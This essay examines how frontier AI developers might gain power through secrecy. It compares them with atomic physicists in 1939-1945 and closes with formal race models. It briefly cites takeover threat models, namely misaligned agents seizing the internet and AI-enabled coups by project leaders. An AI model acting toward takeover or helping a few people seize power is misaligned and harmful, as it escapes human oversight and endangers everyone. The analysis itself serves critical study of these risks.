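# Secrecy and the accumulation of power by AI developers in a race

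## What developers keep secret, and how secrecy gives them power

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models as capable, or nearly as capable, as any that exist. There are only a few. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known; Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also train very large models. Some of the people who run or work at these companies believe that what they are building could cause a catastrophe. They build it anyway, partly because they consider themselves careful and want careful people to have a say in how it turns out. As they work, they learn things that nobody else knows, and they have to decide whom to tell. The physicists who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible faced much the same decision.

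These companies are in a race. Each gains by being first, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, counted this among four main sources of catastrophic risk from AI, because competition can push companies and states to deploy unsafe systems even when that is in nobody's interest. The stakes are partly financial. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies chasing market share and investors' money, with Anthropic in front and preparing to sell shares to the public. Some people think the stakes are far higher. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss the belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as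 the most competent humans, could dominate the world. They quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to keep information from competitors.

### What a developer can withhold, and from whom

"Secrecy" covers several separate decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness has many dimensions, each a matter of degree. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, roughly divides information into technical (papers, data, source code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). For today's companies, a finer division into five categories is more useful.

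AI developers can keep five kinds of information secret. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model. The second is methods, meaning the algorithms, data and amount of computation a rival would need to train something similar from scratch. The third is the level of capability the developer has reached, which may be higher than that of anything it sells. The fourth is the dangers it has found, for example in a test that went badly. The fifth is its beliefs and plans, including when its leaders expect AI to outdo people, how badly they think it could go, and what they would do if they got far ahead.

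Developers can also keep secret their beliefs about where the technology is going, and these can be valuable. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, recounts that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, wrote a long document around 2018 arguing for his "big blob of compute" hypothesis. This was roughly the idea that deep learning would keep improving as developers scaled it up. Amodei never released the document, but he later published a paper on scaling laws, which Ngo credits with alerting many academic researchers to the plausibility of AGI. Until then, hardly anyone beyond a few people in the industry had a written case for where the technology was going.

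The five kinds also differ in what happens when a developer shares them. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and that openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. He was much more doubtful about sharing code and scientific methods, which could make the race closer. He thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects, because it helps people prepare for what is coming but may also make competitors race harder.

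Whom a developer keeps a secret from matters as much as what the secret is. A developer can keep something from the public, governments, rivals or its own staff, and can tell one of these without telling the others. For example, Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that companies report the amount of computation behind their models to regulators, yet none of the developers on her timeline of leading models has published this figure. Outsiders rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. These can be off by as much as a factor of 30, and there are none for almost all the leading models of the past year.

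Some people want public and private disclosures to differ. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer should disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models it uses inside the company. The list is meant both for documents that anyone can read and for private reports under new rules in California, New York and the European Union. The dispute over whether the public should get the fuller version is partly about democracy. Bostrom describes technocrats who fear that a wide debate would produce "more heat than light", and others who think too much is at stake to leave decisions to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

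Rivals are harder to manage than the public, because they hear whatever a company tells the public. Staff are harder still, because they need to know things to do their jobs and they change employers. Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread between companies. Staff are also best placed to notice a danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues include the suppression of internal concerns among the ways an AI organisation could cause an accident.

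### Openness and transparency

People often confuse openness with transparency. Openness means releasing the technology itself, such as model weights, code or methods. Transparency means telling outsiders what a developer has built, what the technology can do, which risks the developer found and how it makes decisions.

Whether a developer releases its models' weights can be a poor guide to how much else it discloses. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 but published no technical report for its flagship. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes Meta as "quite opaque", along with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also release weights. Anthropic does not release its weights, but it publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages.

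Developers can publish hundreds of pages and still leave things out. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Stanford HAI found that Anthropic was one of ten companies that disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact in 2025. Open releases also leave things out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable ones and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data. An "open" model is usually just a file that people can download. Stanford HAI also found that open developers are more transparent on average, but the average doesn't reliably show how transparent any particular company is.

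### Information hazards

The most obvious respectable reason for keeping something secret is that people could get hurt if it spread. The usual term for this risk, "information hazard", comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes harm from lies and mistakes, which is a separate problem.

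Several of the types he lists fit AI quite well. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb, and the weights of a dangerous model seem to belong here. An idea hazard can do harm without such details, because others are more likely to try something and succeed once someone has shown it can be done. Merely announcing a new capability can therefore help imitators. With an attention hazard, the facts are already in the open literature and the harm comes from pointing them out. A published list of the worst things a model can do might be an example.

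Bostrom also lists the competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor learns something that makes it stronger and weakens our position. The harm falls on whoever holds the secret, and the rest of the world may be no worse off, or even better off, when it gets out. A company that declines to publish a training method could be trying to protect the world, its own position, or both, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell which.

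*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security and trade secrets among the interests that people set against transparency. But it also notes that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks, and that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. So security is a better reason to withhold the working details of an attack than to withhold the fact that a model can carry one out, and the burden of gathering the information is seldom much of a reason to withhold it.

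### The influence-first argument

There is another case for silence, and it does not need the information to be dangerous at all. The influence-first argument holds that people who see a danger should first gain power, if need be by withholding information, and then use that power to reduce the danger. It has four premises:

1. The danger is real.
2. Someone will build the technology anyway.
3. Withholding information gains influence that candour would lose.
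4. Those who gain the influence will use it well.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) names loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. He also writes that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He proposes what he calls a race to the top, in which a company builds carefully and succeeds commercially, so that other companies have to compete on safety.

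The "someone" who will build it anyway could be another AI developer, not only a foreign government. Ngo expects that the team behind ChatGPT justified the launch by thinking that another group would do it if they didn't. He adds that the groups most likely to do so were also made up of researchers with safety motives, who were telling themselves the same thing. So whether someone else would build it depends partly on how many people believe that someone else will.

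The claim that developers lose influence by being candid has a technical version and a political one. The technical version is that a lead gives a developer time to make its system safe. Bostrom imagines that the controls for an advanced AI take six months to design, install and test after the rest of the system works. If several rivals are level, a team that spends those six months may let a less careful rival take the lead. A team may also fall behind if its safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that is well ahead because it kept its methods secret can accept the delay without losing its lead.

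The political version of the argument is about being heard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024. He says they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. If lawmakers really are that slow, warning them frankly achieves little, and a leading position in the industry may look more useful.

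Amodei's complaint is about tone and evidence. He does not recommend concealment, and Ritchie quotes him as writing that "the public deserves to know what is going on". But anyone who accepts his account of the backlash gains a motive to sound calmer than they feel, which is only one step from the third premise.

The remaining question is whether developers will use their power well. Amodei says that his company has tried to put caution ahead of speed and prudence ahead of profit, but outsiders have trouble checking this. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to keep research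 and model weights from being released. Someone might do all of these things for selfless or selfish reasons. Karpf takes Amodei's writing seriously and concludes that the rest of us should stop entrusting him with so much power.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, someone can accept that the technology is dangerous and that it is coming, but still think candour would win more allies than it would lose.

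### How secrecy becomes power

Writing about military secrecy, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, said that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power". AI developers can turn secrets into power in three ways.

Secrecy can give a developer a lead that rivals cannot see. Bostrom reasons that if everybody had the same algorithms, the remaining differences between developers would come mainly from computing power and data. Keeping the algorithms secret preserves a further difference. If a developer also hides how capable its models are, competitors who don't know that they are behind have no particular reason to hurry, and they don't learn that the next step is possible. If the hidden model is good at AI research, the developer may also be able to use it to extend the lead. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence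 Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which half of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and participants also said that the need to sell something, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting work against secrecy.

Secrecy can also help a developer keep exclusive use of a capability. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes the extreme case, in which AI surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. If only a few people can use such a system, they might be able to seize power even in an established democracy. Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely to try, along with heads of state and military officials. Exclusive use doesn't strictly require secrecy, since a company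 can announce a model and then refuse to share it, but secrecy helps because people can't demand access to a system they don't know about. In a much milder case that Bostrom mentions, a firm that knows before anyone else that a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading on the knowledge.

Last, secrecy frees developers from outside objection. Ngo argues that the world has strong defences against people who seem to be gathering power, and that these defences respond more to the effect on the balance of power than to anyone's stated reasons. For example, developers who refuse to release their models have drawn strong public criticism, but the public can't object to a model it doesn't know about.

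Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make it easier for a government to see when and where to intervene, perhaps by nationalising a leading project. He thought that publishing code might make intervention harder, because it would spread development across many places and countries and leave less for any one government to take over. A developer that wanted to avoid government intervention could therefore publish a fair amount of code, and look generous for doing so, while keeping its capabilities secret.

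Even when governments and the public are paying attention, they need to know how much time they have. Ritchie explains that chip factories, data centres and electricity grids limit the pace of AI progress if it comes mostly from more computation, but that there are far fewer limits if it comes mostly from better know-how. Developers could help settle which source matters more by publishing a number they already have. When outsiders cannot work out the pace, the people who can are free to make the early decisions alone. Critics call it a concentration of power if those decisions leave a few people able to act on everyone else without effective checks.

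## The atomic physicists, 1939 to 1945

In January 1939 news reached New York that physicists and chemists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee there, had worried about such a discovery for more than five years. He had realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's response. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected that he wanted money, and found scientific secrecy alien.

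The discovery of fission made the matter urgent. Nobody yet knew whether a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. When Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it. Szilard turned out to be right about the danger, which is the first premise of the influence-first argument, though most of the best-qualified people doubted it at the time.

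### Szilard's campaign and the French refusal

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem. By his own recollection, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission does release neutrons.

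Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. Within a few weeks, Szilard and his friends had assembled most of an international pact. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them and the cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

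The pact still needed the agreement of the French, who replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless, since it concerned a few neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish.

The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to one letter that the *Physical Review* had printed before all the Americans joined. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with marginal positions at the Columbia laboratory. If somebody else published first,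 they might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that a bomb was many years away, and they were right about the only kind that anyone had then considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

A good part of the French refusal to keep quiet came from the race itself. Keeping quiet made sense for the French only if they trusted everyone else to do the same, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have given them more reason to trust the others.

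On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart holds that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries. But it is hard to say how long silence would have delayed them. The historian David Holloway stresses that physicists in several countries were already following the same lines of research (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018).

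### How American journals went quiet

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. Those in the United States, which was still neutral, continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper, which found a strong possibility of making a nuclear reactor work. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet established reputations. The government's uranium committee did almost nothing. In April an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

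In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it, but in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process.

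Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, took the opportunity to write to journal editors. On his own initiative, he asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates. Within weeks the physicists controlled everything that American journals printed about fission, without any order from the government.

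The atomic physicists were too late to keep some useful work secret. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had already published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. He later recalled wondering whether he should publish it. According to Holloway, two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the method to calculate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium.

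### The graphite measurements

The most famous of the withheld results concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The two practical candidates were graphite, which was common, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. The absorption cross section, an area measured in barns, describes how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron, so a smaller one makes a better moderator. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructs what each side measured.

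In Germany, Werner Heisenberg predicted that carbon would have a cross section of 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), and a colleague calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. At Columbia in April 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured 3.0 millibarns with about four tons of commercial graphite. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the Columbia group, also asked him to.

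In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made the same kind of measurement in Heidelberg. They put a neutron source inside a sphere of Siemens graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread before the graphite absorbed them. This distance, the diffusion length L, gives the absorption cross section σₐ through the formula

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²),

where N is the number of atoms in a given volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, meaning that the neutron bounces off. They got 9.2 millibarns. They then burned some of the graphite, found that the impurities in the ash accounted for 1.7, and concluded that pure carbon absorbed 7.5, give or take 1. This was too close to the limit, and Bothe advised against graphite.

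Most of the unexplained absorption came from boron, which captures neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter. Bothe missed it because it escapes as vapour when graphite burns. Fermi burned some American graphite in the same month and was equally puzzled.

| Graphite | Value at the time (millibarns) | Value corrected by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Bothe 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
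| Ordinary American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Purified American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Historians long thought that Germany failed to build a working reactor because Fermi withheld his measurement of carbon. Weart wrote that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because the Germans would have learned that carbon worked and would not have relied entirely on heavy water. After the war, Heisenberg also blamed Bothe's measurement.

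Park and colleagues reject this. Both sides used a scattering value that was about a fifth too low, and Fermi's 3.0 came close to the modern figure of about 3.2 only because of another error in his method. More importantly, the German physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment, and the German army knew about it when it reviewed the project in February 1942. The army still rejected graphite because it believed nobody could make it purer in practice. American manufacturers were able to make purer graphite because they had an exceptionally clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority in war production. Siemens had used imported American coke until January 1940 and then had to use worse material, while German steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind.

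One piece of evidence against this is that in 1947 a Siemens manager told Heisenberg the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant using hotter furnaces, which drive off other impurities but not boron. If they are right, the secret Szilard fought hardest to keep probably set Germany back rather little.

German secrecy did some harm to German judgement, however. The army shared reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had known it, and had used the better scattering value he adopted in 1944, he would have put the absorption cross-section of pure carbon at 5.0 millibarns, almost exactly the figure the Americans were using. He would then have known what was wrong with his graphite, though he still would not have had a clean supply.

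### Flerov notices the silence

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits on its own, wanted his country to resume the nuclear research that the German invasion had interrupted. When he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, he concluded that the Americans must have a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. *Georgy Flerov*, a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes his warning that if the West got the bomb first, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work.

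Breit's committee had kept the contents of the papers from foreign readers, but an attentive reader could infer from their absence that the subject had become important. Flerov noticed because nuclear physicists had published many papers until 1940 and then stopped, a change he could not have seen in a field that had always been secret.

His inference may not have mattered much. Nobody is sure that Stalin saw the letter. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet intelligence already had better information. In October 1941 an agent in London, almost certainly John Cairncross, had passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in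 September 1942, after more intelligence arrived, some of it about German work.

### What Congress knew and what Moscow knew

By then the army controlled the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, and its managers had to hide it from Congress while asking Congress for money. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* recounts that Congress authorised $800 million for the project in 1944 without realising it. Officials told the congressional leaders but not most of the other members, who voted for funds with innocuous names.

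*Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) shows how the War Department handled questions from Congress about the project. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote it on 25 February 1945, when about 120,000 people worked on the project and congressmen were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. The department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plant in Washington State. Patterson had recently told a House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had cost $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions. Now Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested letting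 four members of Congress, chosen for their discretion, visit the main sites.

Patterson gave security as the reason for all this. It was a good reason to hide the design of the bomb, but a much weaker one to hide the price of roads, which he was willing to disclose as soon as Engel became troublesome. The War Department kept its money and freedom of action by withholding information from Congress, which supports the third premise of the influence-first argument, that withholding information gains influence that candour would lose.

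Truman did not learn what his committee had been asking about until he became president in April 1945. Stalin had known about the project long before then. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet agents also reported that the Americans planned a test for about 10 July 1945; it took place on 16 July. The project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* applies this contrast to AI companies. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of that project and have some reason to give its scientists most of the credit, but Holloway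 also thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly.

### The atmospheric ignition calculation

Secrecy also left a handful of physicists to settle a question that concerned everyone alive. In 1942 Teller suggested that a fission explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The heat from that fusion would set off more fusion, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

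Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon judged this to be practically impossible. The argument is that hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it by radiation, and if it loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that the air always lost energy faster, but added that the argument was complex, its experimental basis was unsatisfactory, and more work was highly desirable.

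The physicists were right, and a public debate in 1942 would have alerted Germany. But everyone who checked the calculation worked on the project, and nobody outside it had a chance to find a mistake or to say what level of risk was acceptable.

### When Germany dropped out

Many of the physicists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But in 1942 the German army decided that its uranium project would not affect the war soon enough, and handed it to the civilian education ministry. German secrecy kept the Allies from finding out. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), their fears lasted until an American intelligence mission called Alsos dispelled them in 1944. By then the second premise, that someone will build the technology anyway, had been false of Germany for more than two years.

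Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Historians usually count him as the only scientist who quit the project for that reason. By his own later account, he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so he could not give his real reason to people who might have agreed with him. Two months later, Engel was demanding to know what the money was for, but he could not ask whether the project was still needed now that the Germans had stopped.

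By then the project had acquired other purposes. On 23 April, Groves (1945), the project's military head, justified the bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Germany was two weeks from surrender, so its absence from his statement of purpose is not surprising, but its defeat could not have satisfied the aim of staying ahead.

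In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department a report against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead for more than a few years, because the basic science was widely known, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. A panel of four senior project scientists, including Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he had already tried and failed to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.

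This part of the story most damages the fourth premise, that those who gain the influence will use it well. One can defend the decision to bomb Japan, but the people who first called for secrecy did not make it. Szilard gained his early influence by being candid with his own government. He worked with Albert Einstein to alert President Roosevelt, while trying to keep results from Germany. Once the army controlled the project, secrecy also protected its decisions from Szilard.

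### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, thought the worst danger would come after the war. Other countries would learn to make the bomb whatever the Americans did, so secrecy could bring only a temporary advantage, followed by an arms race. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the project before the weapon was ready, while the news could still be taken as an offer of cooperation. The countries could then treat the bomb as a common threat and let each other carry out inspections. He favored openness about the bomb's existence and consequences but did not propose sharing its design. He put his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but that September they agreed to keep the secret and to look into Bohr's activities in case he leaked it to the Russians.

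Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began his history of the Soviet bomb but no longer held it by the time he finished. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, and finds it hard to imagine Stalin seeing the weapon as a common threat. Stalin might have asked for technical details, and if the Americans had refused, he would probably have taken the announcement as a threat.

The committee advising Truman on the bomb had recommended telling Stalin about it, but at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. The historian David Holloway thinks Truman should have said more. Stalin already knew about the project, so a fuller statement would have given away very little, and Holloway believes it might have reduced the bomb's damage to US-Soviet relations. Washington and Moscow had no serious discussion of the bomb until United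 Nations talks began in June 1946.

By that time Stalin was racing to build a bomb. In May 1945 the Soviet project's leaders had asked for another 400 people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people. The scale and speed of the Soviet effort were largely a response to the American one, though the Soviet Union might well have built a bomb eventually anyway.

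Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) describes a plan the Americans briefly considered in early 1946, which explicitly relied on international control of nuclear materials rather than on secrecy. Truman and his more hawkish advisers disliked it. In April a Senate committee added a severe secrecy provision to the bill that would govern atomic energy in the United States.

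## Models of a race: is it safer when rivals know where they stand?

It isn't obvious whether a race becomes safer when the competitors know where they stand. In the race to build the atomic bomb, Stalin hurried because he knew the Americans were ahead, and the Americans had hurried partly because they didn't know that Germany had dropped out. An AI developer that hides its progress can argue that its rivals would cut corners if they knew how close they were. A critic can answer that rivals who are kept in the dark assume the worst and cut corners for that reason. Researchers have built mathematical models to find out when each is right.

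### The leader's safety depends on the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

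A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins without causing a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is the share of the value it loses because the rival won. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore gains by overtaking when

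s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader goes above Δ/e, the laggard overtakes it. If the leader goes below, it takes extra risk for nothing. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e),

which is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried a safety of 0.6, the laggard could win with a safety of just under 0.4. It would overtake, because that is better for it than the 0.3 it would get from the leader's victory. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the gap were 0.5 and the enmity 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety. The laggard never wins in these cases, but it makes the race dangerous when it is close enough to threaten the leader.

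### When more information raises the danger

To see what information does, Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. They then compared three conditions. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In the private condition each team knows only its own, and in the public condition everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

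| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When capabilities are private, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, a strong team also cuts corners if it sees that its rival is equally strong. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close in capability falls only as 1/µ. This is why public information is more dangerous in both rows where µ is 2.

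Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, and write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other. But their own formulas give exceptions, as in the top row of the table, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less. In that case, publishing every team's capability lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

The low numbers in the "unknown" column also support secrecy less than they appear to. Armstrong and colleagues thought this condition was close to the real one in 2013, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A developer today can test its own models and can hardly avoid knowing the results, even if it hides them from competitors, so in practice the choice is between the private and public conditions.

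The danger in the model depends on enmity as well as information. Lower enmity reduces the danger or leaves it at zero in every condition, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. A developer that hides its capability to avoid a close race may therefore raise the enmity that makes close races dangerous.

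### Decisive races and lucky ones

In the 2013 model the smallest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck, and a weaker group sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the same set-up, with two states in place of the teams, but made winning a matter of probability. If k is a state's score, its capability minus its safety, then

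chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, or how much a small lead in score improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. In the limit of infinite m, the leader always wins and the model becomes the same as the 2013 one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three conditions and found that disclosure has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less hard, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger in less decisive races, making public information safer, while the second is larger in more decisive races, making private information safer. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the change occurs at about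 m = 6. The unknown condition is never more dangerous than the private one.

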